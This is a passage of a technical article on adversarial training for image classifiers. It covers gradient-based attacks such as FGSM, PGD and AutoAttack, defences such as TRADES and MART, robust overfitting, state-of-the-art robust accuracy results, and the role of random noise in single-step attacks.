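# Adversarial training with gradient-based perturbations, and how random noise relates to distributionally robust optimisation

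## Adversarial examples and the training problem they pose

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool. An algorithm slightly alters each training input to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered input. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes adversarial training as the most effective defence against such alterations. Most of the experiments concern image classifiers. Many versions also add random noise at some stage. Distributionally robust optimisation, a separate body of theory, deals with training a model to do well under the worst of a set of data distributions. It offers one way of working out what the noise does.

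### Two gradients

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. For an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072 because the image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. The probabilities also depend on the classifier's weights θ, often many millions of numbers, which are chosen during training.

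To choose them one needs a measure of error. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is a number that is high when the network with weights θ does badly on z, where z is an input x together with its correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss,

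min over θ of E[ ℓ(z; θ) ],

where E stands for the average over the data. The standard procedure takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (how fast the loss changes as each weight changes), and moves the weights a little way against it.

The same computation can also give the gradient with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss changes as each colour value changes while the weights stay fixed. Ordinary training does not use this second gradient. An attacker can use it to choose which way to change each colour value, because a small step along the gradient raises the loss.

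### Adversarial examples

Lecture notes from MIT define adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker crafts to make a model misbehave in a chosen way. The typical case is a photograph with a change too faint to see that still flips the predicted label.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains why small perturbations can change the class predicted by a network built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear on each of many small regions. Suppose the sign of its output Φ(x) decides between two classes. Within one region, the distance from x to the nearest point where the sign flips is |Φ(x)| divided by the length of the gradient of Φ. An adversarial example is therefore close to x when the margin |Φ(x)| is small or the gradient is large.

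High dimension makes the effect stronger. Suppose a toy linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. An attack that shifts every input by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by about 9.6. Random noise that shifts every input by the same amount, but with random signs, typically moves the output by less than 0.2 because the contributions mostly cancel.

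The field defines "slightly" using norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation δ is its largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. The ball of radius ε contains every perturbation whose norm is at most ε. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual radii for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale used in image files. Neither ball contains the other. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 ball, while the ℓ2 ball allows a change of 0.5 to one colour value if the rest stay fixed.

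Choosing a radius also assumes that the original label stays correct for every perturbation within it. This is false at large radii. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. The assumption can fail even at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the attacked images that fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because some of the images no longer match their original labels.

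### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given radius, and it depends a good deal on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network in two ways and attacked both at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Their strongest attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and projects the input back into the ball of that radius after each step.

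| Training | No attack | One gradient step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

A weaker attack makes a network look more robust. Because a failed attack does not rule out the perturbations it did not try, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the share of inputs that are safe. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on that share. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines it as the share of inputs for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within the radius succeeds.

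Most recent work reports results under AutoAttack, a fixed battery of several attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on CIFAR-10 by this measure, when the best ordinary classifiers were close to 100% on unaltered images, and their scaling laws predict a plateau at about 90%. Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026), at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, score between 82% and 94% on these images, against 99.44% for the ordinary reference model, and much of the gap remains when the two networks share an architecture.

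### A maximum inside a minimum

Ordinary training minimises an average loss. Mądry and colleagues let an adversary act on each input first. Write z + δ for the example whose input has moved by δ while its label has stayed the same. The adversarial risk is the average over the data of the highest loss within reach, and adversarial training seeks the weights that make it smallest:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(z + δ; θ) ].

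The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that most increases the network's loss on a given example, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep the loss small even under that perturbation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves et al., 2026) still states the task in this form.

The maximum is inside the average, so the attack has to solve a separate inner problem for each image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, stress that one therefore cannot update a single perturbation alongside the weights, as standard methods for min-max problems do. The more steps the attack takes for each image, the slower training becomes.

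The formulation is attractive because a low inner maximum would guarantee robustness. With cross-entropy, a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the correct label has more than half the probability. If the inner maximum for an image is below ln 2, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction. But an attack finds only some perturbation, and the loss there is a lower bound on the maximum, so a low loss during adversarial training can mean either that the network is robust or that the attack is poor.

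### Danskin's theorem

In the outer problem, the worst perturbation changes with the weights, but by Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, the weight update can ignore this change if the worst perturbation is unique. Let δ* be the only perturbation that maximises the loss at the current weights. The gradient of the inner maximum with respect to θ then equals the gradient of ℓ(z + δ*; θ) with δ* treated as a constant. The movement of δ* drops out of the derivative because, at a maximum, a small allowed shift in δ does not increase the loss to first order.

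Adversarial training is simple to run. The algorithm attacks each image in the batch, replaces the originals with the altered images, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights.

The theorem requires a loss that is smooth in the weights and a δ* that is the true maximiser. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks satisfy neither condition, because ReLUs put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only local maxima. They reply that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region. The update therefore still makes progress against an adversary confined to that region, though this is a weaker claim than progress against the worst case. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a badly suboptimal perturbation can give a misleading update, and notes that practitioners generally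 stop the search early. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for approximate maximisers, but it is hard to know whether an attack on a large network gets close enough to the maximum for this version to apply.

Even a training step computed at an exact maximiser may not lower the adversarial loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers it, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises it, whatever the step size. The problem arises when two perturbations are equally bad and the weight change that helps most against one makes the other worse. An update based on only one of them then raises the maximum loss. Latorre and colleagues built a method that picks better directions,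 and it made faster progress early in training on CIFAR-10. But for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling the signals between layers), plain PGD training ended up ahead, and they say that current theory cannot explain why.

The theorem therefore motivates the procedure but does not justify it, and the support for the procedure is empirical. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, but reports that the training works in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

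### Why the inner problem is hard

If the loss were a concave function of the input, gradient ascent would find its maximum. A neural network's loss has many local maxima, and the one gradient ascent approaches depends on where it starts. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, adds that the inner search lacks an advantage of ordinary training. Networks usually have far more weights than they need to fit the data, which tends to make good weights easy to find, whereas a perturbation has only as many free coordinates as the input.

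*Reluplex* (2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is both exact and fast on every network is very unlikely to exist. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) extends this hardness to the inner problem when the perturbation set is a box, such as the ℓ∞ ball. Approximation can be hard too. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the smallest adversarial perturbation in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) to within a factor of roughly ln n, for a network with n neurons. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing the greatest sensitivity of a ReLU network to its input is NP-hard even with only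 two layers.

These results all concern the worst network one could construct, and the inner problem may be easier for trained networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The maxima it reached lay far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient methods are unlikely to find much higher losses, though they acknowledge that it cannot exclude an isolated, much higher peak. Every practical method of adversarial training approximates the inner problem and depends on that approximation being good.

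### Where randomness comes in

Nothing in the min-max problem is random apart from the draw of the data. The methods people actually use are full of randomness, which can enter in four places:

- The starting point of the attack. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point in the ball around each image, and faster methods do the same before a single gradient step.
- Every step of the attack. Robey adds fresh noise to each gradient step, so that the attack draws a sample from a distribution of damaging perturbations and does not simply climb to one peak.
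- The training input, with no attack. One adds, say, Gaussian noise to each image and trains on the result.
- The network at test time. The network in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) starts from random internal states, so the same image can produce different outputs, and the main test of its robustness uses an attack that averages over 20 random draws.

In distributionally robust optimisation, the adversary picks a whole distribution of inputs. These four uses of randomness also involve distributions, but that alone does not make them distributionally robust optimisation. Training on images with Gaussian noise minimises the average loss under one fixed distribution, with no maximisation. An attack with a random start still searches for a single bad point. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) explains that the min-max problem above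 is already equivalent to minimising the worst-case loss over distributions, without any added noise. Which of the four uses of randomness, if any, amounts to training against a set of distributions, and what is in that set?

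## How gradients are used to generate training perturbations

The inner problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large network, so attacks replace the loss around an image with a linear approximation. A simple formula gives the allowed perturbation that maximises this approximation. The attack that needs the least computation uses this perturbation directly. Stronger attacks take a short step in its direction, recompute it, and repeat.

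### One step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, taken at the unaltered image. For a small perturbation δ,

ℓ(z + δ; θ) ≈ ℓ(z; θ) + g·δ,

where g·δ multiplies each coordinate of g by the matching coordinate of δ and adds up the products. Only g·δ depends on the perturbation, so the linearised inner problem is to make g·δ as large as possible inside the ball.

Under an ℓ∞ limit each coordinate may move by up to ε whatever the others do. Coordinate i helps most if it moves the full distance in the direction of its own gradient's sign, which adds ε|gᵢ|. The exact solution is therefore

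δ = ε sign(g),

and it raises the linearised loss by ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014. Taking signs looks crude, since a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. But under an ℓ∞ limit, holding one pixel back leaves no extra room for the others.

An ℓ2 limit, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, constrains all the coordinates jointly. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along g. The linearised loss therefore increases most when δ is the normalised gradient scaled by ε, δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, which raises it by ε‖g‖₂.

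A perturbation δ of norm at most ε can raise the linearised loss by at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient g, and the worst-case perturbation reaches this limit. The dual norm is the largest value of g·δ over the unit ball of the original norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The worst-case ℓ1 perturbation therefore changes only the coordinate whose gradient is largest in absolute value. With g = (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the linearised loss rises by 0.08 under an ℓ∞ constraint, about 0.055 under ℓ2 and 0.05 under ℓ1.

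| Ball | Best perturbation | Rise in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.08 |
| ℓ2 | (0.037, −0.091, 0.018) | about 0.055 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.1, 0) | 0.05 |

The sign step gains more because the ℓ∞ ball contains the other two. At the radii commonly used for CIFAR-10, however, the comparison depends on the gradient. If all 3,072 entries have the same size, a sign step at 8/255 raises the linearised loss about 3.5 times as much as an ℓ2 step at 0.5. If one entry dominates, the ℓ2 step raises it much more. In practice, attacks within the ℓ2 radius seem to be weaker. *VanillaBench* lists 87.28% accuracy under attack for the most robust network at that radius, compared with 75.28% for the best one at the ℓ∞ radius.

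Colour values must stay between 0 and 1, so implementations clip the altered image to that range. After a sign step, the clipped image still exactly solves the linearised problem, because the two limits together restrict each coordinate to an interval, and the clipped value is at the end that maximises the linearised loss. This no longer holds for an ℓ2 step, because clipping makes the perturbation smaller than the ℓ2 limit allows.

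FGSM's weakness is its linear approximation. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions, and changing every colour value by 8/255 usually crosses many of their boundaries. Beyond them, g no longer describes how the loss changes, and the loss may even be lower at the end of the step than halfway. Networks trained on FGSM steps can also fail completely against stronger attacks. The next section covers the reasons, along with random starting points.

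### Several steps

The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Iterated FGSM, also called the basic iterative method, does this from the unaltered image. PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, starts from a random point. For a batch of images x and K steps of size α, it runs like this:

1. Start: draw δ at random from the ball of radius ε.
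2. Gradient: run x + δ forward through the network to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient g at that point. The weights stay fixed.
3. Step: add α sign(g) to δ for an ℓ∞ ball, or α g/‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 ball.
4. Projection: move δ to the nearest point of the ball. For ℓ∞ this means cutting each coordinate off at −ε and ε. For ℓ2 it means shrinking δ to length ε if it has become longer.
5. Clipping: set any value of x + δ below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. This only moves values back towards the original image, so δ stays in the ball.
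6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until K steps are done, then update the weights on x + δ.

Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 with a radius of 8/255, which are common settings. For example, suppose a colour value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale starts with a shift of +3 and has a positive gradient throughout. Its shift goes to +5, +7 and +9, and projection cuts the +9 back to +8. A value of 250 with the same start stops at +5, because clipping limits it to 255. Ten steps of 2 cover 20 units and the ball is only 16 wide, so ten steps are enough for any coordinate to cross it.

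Each attack step requires one forward and one backward pass, and the weight update requires one more of each, so ten-step training should take eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues report a factor of nine, probably because the attack's backward passes can skip the gradients for the weights. The factor can be lower on small networks. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed PGD training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. An ordinary epoch took about 5.4 seconds and each attack step added 2.65 seconds, so training took about six times as long with ten steps and about twenty times as long with forty. The steps cannot run in parallel because each one needs the perturbation produced by the previous one.

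The number of attack steps needed seems to depend on the stage of training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches, on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. They trained for a long time on shrunken images and then briefly on full-size ones. In the long stage, going from one attack step to three doubled the compute but left the final robust accuracy at 52.5%. In the short stage, the same change raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.0% to 73.0%. One-step attacks were good enough early on, at least in a schedule that ended with stronger ones.

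### Reusing gradients

Shafahi and colleagues proposed free adversarial training in 2019. It relies on the fact that one backward pass can produce both the weight gradients and the input gradient, since computing the weight gradients already involves nearly all the work needed for the input gradient. PGD training uses only the input gradient during the attack and only the weight gradients during the weight update.

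The free method processes the same batch m times in a row, each time using the input gradient to update the perturbation so that the loss increases, and the weight gradient to update the weights so that the loss decreases. Training then makes 1/m as many passes through the data, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training. The final perturbation from each batch is the starting point for the next.

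The method makes two compromises. It computes the input gradient using the weights from before the update, so the perturbation is always slightly out of date. It also carries the perturbation over from one batch to the next, but that perturbation was computed for different images and is only an arbitrary starting point. Each image therefore gets only m attack steps before the method moves to the next batch.

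Johnson and Rim sort attempts to reduce the computation into three groups. The first relies on reuse. The second cuts the number of steps, usually to one, and then corrects the resulting instability. The third replaces the search for a perturbation with a penalty added to the loss. The simplest penalty comes from the linearised problem. If the loss were linear across the ball, the inner maximum would equal ℓ(z; θ) plus ε times the dual norm of g, and one could minimise that sum directly without a search. When the loss is curved, a small gradient at the image guarantees little about the loss elsewhere in the ball, so later methods in this group also penalise curvature or departures from linearity.

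### Changing the training loss: TRADES and MART

Plain adversarial training fits the network to attacked images only, and accuracy on unaltered images suffers. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, separates the two aims. Write p(x) for the list of class probabilities that the network gives to input x. The TRADES problem is

min over θ of E[ ℓ(z; θ) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ].

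The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. This term penalises the largest change in the network's prediction that any perturbation in the ball can cause, whether or not the original prediction was right.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image and 0.6 at the worst perturbation. The first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. The loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.24 with β = 5, and in the second case more than nine tenths of it comes from the divergence. A network that returned the same probabilities for every image would have zero divergence, and only the first term keeps training from producing such a network. Raising β therefore gives more weight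 to stability inside the ball, at the expense of accuracy on unaltered images.

The trade-off rate is not constant. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied β for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated training images.

| β | AutoAttack | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.22% | 95.21% |
| 3 | 71.31% | 94.35% |
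| 4 | 71.06% | 94.07% |
| 5 | 70.98% | 93.39% |
| 6 | 70.69% | 93.07% |

As expected, accuracy on unaltered images falls steadily as β increases. Robust accuracy barely changes and may fall slightly. Differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance, but there is no sign that raising β above 3 makes this network more robust. Earlier work found that 5 was best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that long dominated this benchmark, so β needs retuning for each architecture.

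TRADES also changes the attack during training, because PGD now climbs the divergence and ignores the label. At δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the attack has to start a little away from the image. (Both PGD and TRADES have versions in which the adversary shifts the whole data set under a Wasserstein limit, which a later section covers.)

MART, a method from 2020, keeps the divergence but weights it by one minus the probability of the correct label on the unaltered image, so an image whose correct label has probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1. The reasoning is that consistency matters most on images that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong before any attack. The main term of MART's loss is a cross-entropy on the attacked image, with an added penalty on the most probable wrong label. The attack uses gradient ascent on ordinary cross-entropy.

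### Changing the attack's objective

Cross-entropy is a poor loss for an attacker to use when the network is very confident. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Let m be the margin, the correct logit minus the largest other logit. With two classes, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope with respect to m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is about two billionths at a margin of 20. A sign step doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size, but rounding errors can make the signs wrong when the gradient is this small.

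The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 avoids this by working on the margin itself. In its ℓ2 form it looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( m(x + δ), −κ ),

where c balances the two terms and κ sets how confidently wrong the network has to be before the attacker is satisfied. The margin has the same slope whether the network is confident or not. The attack also reverses the usual question: instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius, it seeks the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

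For benchmarks with a fixed radius, people often run PGD with a margin loss. Bartoldson and colleagues used this attack, with forty steps per image, for the plots behind their scaling laws. They report that it gives accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does and takes far less compute.

### Weak attacks and AutoAttack

Much early work on defences reported that they were robust when they were not. Johnson and Rim cite a 2018 survey of the defences at a single conference, which found that most relied on obfuscated gradients and that attackers who knew this could get around them. A network has obfuscated gradients when its loss is so flat, jagged or random near an image that the gradient gives no useful direction. Gradient attacks then fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

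The effect is easy to reproduce today. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network samples a label, sometimes choosing one at random to explore, and receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 5% with ordinary training and 56% with reinforcement learning, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by two or three points. Judged by PGD alone, that would look better than much of the early literature on adversarial training. But perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained network of the same design also fooled the new one. Reinforcement learning had made the network's gradients smaller and less stable in direction, but had not removed the damaging perturbations.

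Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the method with adversarial training. The combination scored 36.27% against a strong gradient attack, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. That comparison is open to the same suspicion because the attack again depends on gradients. Their reported gains against attacks that transfer perturbations or only query the network are better evidence.

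Running a weak attack for longer does not necessarily make it strong. Johnson and Rim attacked an ordinary MNIST network with twenty runs of 1,000 PGD steps each and fooled it on 9.79% of the test images, while AutoAttack fooled it on 28.01% at the same radius. This weakens the evidence Mądry and colleagues drew from the agreement between PGD runs with different starting points. The runs may agree as much because they share an objective and step rule as because they come close to the maximum loss.

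AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, standardises the test. It has four parts:

- PGD on cross-entropy, with a step size that the attack adjusts as it goes.
- The same procedure on a ratio of logit differences, which aims at particular wrong labels and which a defender cannot defeat by rescaling the logits.
- An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
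- Square Attack, which tries random square patches, keeps those that help, and uses no gradient at all.

An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if all four of its attacks fail. The settings are fixed, so a defender cannot choose ones that weaken the attacks. Accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network trained with a single-step method that keeps 51.31% accuracy under fifty-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

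The full battery of four attacks takes a lot of computation, so some groups run only part of it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a fixed quarter of the test images and fewer attacks, which gives scores about half a point above those on the public leaderboard. A fixed test can also overrate a defence that happens to block these four attacks and no others. For unusual defences, an attack designed against the specific defence is still the better check.

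### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can usually train until they fit the training images almost perfectly without losing much accuracy on new ones. But Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting.

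Their finding changed how people read the earlier comparisons, because plain PGD training, stopped near its peak robust accuracy, did about as well as TRADES and other later methods. Some of the progress that papers had credited to new losses therefore came from the choice of when to stop training. Using the test images to choose the stopping point inflates the score, however. One widely copied 2023 recipe instead set aside the first 1,024 training images and measured robust accuracy on them with forty-step PGD after every pass through the training data.

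Adding more data works better than stopping training early. A diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures, can produce any number of new images like those in CIFAR-10, and a network that rarely trains on the same image twice has little to memorise. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in training and measured robust accuracy with forty-step PGD.

| Share of generated images | Unaltered images | PGD, 40 steps |
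|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

They did not stop early, so the result in the first row includes any loss from overfitting, and vision transformers are known to need a lot of data. A WideResNet would probably gain less. Still, the seventeen-point gain is far larger than the effect of any choice of β in the earlier table. The network trained only on generated images is within a quarter of a point of the best, so the original photographs hardly matter by the end.

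### Robust accuracy in late 2026

The models with the highest published robust accuracy still train on perturbations generated by PGD, and their gains come from more data, larger networks and longer training. The ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Network | AutoAttack | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 300 million generated images, TRADES |
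| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | 50 million generated images, long training, TRADES |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 75.28% | a filter added after training |
| ImageNet | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 62.12% | the same filter |
| ImageNet | ViT-g, Wang and colleagues | 71.0% | a billion weights, over a billion web images |

Sources from 2026 disagree about which model leads on CIFAR-10. In July, *VanillaBench* put the MeanSparse network at the top of RobustBench, the public leaderboard for AutoAttack results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June, ranks Bartoldson and colleagues first, and *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October, still describes their 74% as the state of the art. These two papers may have used an older copy of the leaderboard or left out additions made after training.

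*MeanSparse* (2024) describes such an addition. It puts a filter in front of every activation function in a network that has already been adversarially trained. The filter replaces each internal signal with its training-set average if the two are close, and otherwise lets it through. This is meant to remove small variations that an attacker can exploit and that carry little information about the class. The network behind the 75.28% is very probably that of Bartoldson and colleagues, since the architecture is the same and the accuracy on unaltered images is almost identical, so the filter would add about one and a half percentage points. This result calls for some caution, because a filter that is flat near the average has no gradient there, which is one way gradients become obfuscated. Square Attack partly guards against being misled by this, but it is the least precise attack in the battery.

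For the WideResNet itself, the gain came from dividing compute better between network size and training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to hundreds of training runs and concluded that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59%, about a point more than the earlier one with 267 million. Under the scaling laws, the best use of extra compute depends on the quality of the generated images. If the images are poor, most of it should go into a larger network, and if they are good, the network and the data should grow at about the same rate.

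Wu and colleagues tested the effects of model size and training time separately. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 passes and 72.52% when trained three times as long. The larger one reached 72.17% after 2,000 passes and 74.97% after 10,000. Architecture also helps. In the ImageNet tests of *EasyRobust* (2025), a small vision transformer beat a convolutional network of similar size by 4.3 points under AutoAttack.

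On ImageNet, the network of Wang and colleagues is almost nine points ahead of the best RobustBench entry. It trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web, whereas nearly all the ImageNet models on the leaderboard used no extra data. Because captions are not class labels, the method needs a different loss. A fixed text encoder turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the image network learns to give each picture numbers close to those of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. The attack perturbs the picture to worsen that match. Most of the training used images of 112 by 112 pixels and a single attack step, and a much shorter final stage used full-size images and three steps. In a smaller test, shrinking the images in this way cut the compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points. Although the big network trained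 only against ℓ∞ perturbations, it also beat the previous best results for ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks by 14.2 and 12.9 points.

None of these records is new, as the latest model that *VanillaBench* found on RobustBench in July 2026 dated from 2024. Scaling alone will not help much on CIFAR-10, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. Part of the gap to human performance exists because some attacked images no longer match their labels. The researchers counted 727 such images among the 2,629 that fooled their network. Excluding them raises its accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

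*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal, in addition to its generated images. This improved accuracy on both clean and adversarial images for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes) and ImageNet, with and without large amounts of generated data. The result suggests that diffusion models contain useful information that their images alone do not convey.

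### Training without input gradients

All the methods described so far, including the penalties that replace the attack, differentiate the loss or the network with respect to the input. In August 2026 Johnson and Rim proposed a method that does not, though it still uses ordinary gradients to update the weights.

The method uses what the ReLUs remove at each hidden layer. Subtracting the signal before the ReLUs from the signal after them gives a vector that takes almost no computation beyond the forward pass. Johnson and Rim show that, at a given input, the whole network equals a fixed affine map, obtained by removing every ReLU, plus a correction that these vectors determine. With L layers, the correction acts along at most L − 1 input directions. If small perturbations harm the network through this correction, only those few directions matter, and no search is necessary.

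During training, the algorithm takes the difference vector at each hidden layer and passes it through the remaining layers to the output, omitting their ReLUs. It multiplies the result by a random number between −1 and 1 and adds it to the network's actual output. The penalty is the cross-entropy between this shifted output and the label the network predicted before the shift. Training then becomes a plain minimisation with no maximisation step.

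Johnson and Rim provide good evidence that the directions matter. Their MNIST network has seven of them in a 784-dimensional space. Removing those seven from AutoAttack's perturbations reduced the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.42%.

The robustness results are more modest. The radii here are fractions of each image's own Euclidean length, and the figures are accuracies under AutoAttack.

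| Relative ℓ2 radius | Ordinary training | No input gradients | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim stress that the new method matches three-step PGD training up to a radius of 0.02 and forty-step training up to 0.012. But an ordinary network does nearly as well at those radii, so any defence can add very little, and the defended networks differ by at most fourteen test images out of 10,000. At larger radii the method gives real protection, though clearly less than PGD. Under ℓ∞ attacks it does worse than PGD at every radius they report, by 35 points at 0.15. They expected this decline because the directions describe the network only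 close to the original image.

The new method trains 8.7 times faster than forty-step training, but three-step training is the fairer comparison. Three-step training takes an estimated 13.4 seconds per pass through the data, against 12.7 for the new method, and produces a more robust network in every robustness test. The comparison may also favour the new method, because its network was the best of 25 random initialisations and Johnson and Rim mention no such selection for the PGD networks. They make no claim beyond MNIST. They were the first to show that a network can gain some robustness without any input gradient. The gain does not seem to come from obfuscated gradients, because perturbations generated on other networks did less damage than those that AutoAttack computed on the network directly.

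## What a random starting point does in adversarial training

Networks trained on plain FGSM steps often lose all their robustness partway through training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that adding random noise to each image before the gradient step can prevent this. Researchers have since disagreed about why. The noise might change the problem that training solves, or it might only change how the attack searches for a solution.

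### One formula for single-step attacks

With one formula, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, cover most of the single-step attacks that people use in training:

δ = ψ( η + α sign(g) ).

Here η is random noise, g is the gradient of the loss at the noisy image x + η, and α is the step size. The function ψ either clips the result to the ball of radius ε or leaves it unchanged. Plain FGSM and three noisy variants are special cases of this formula.

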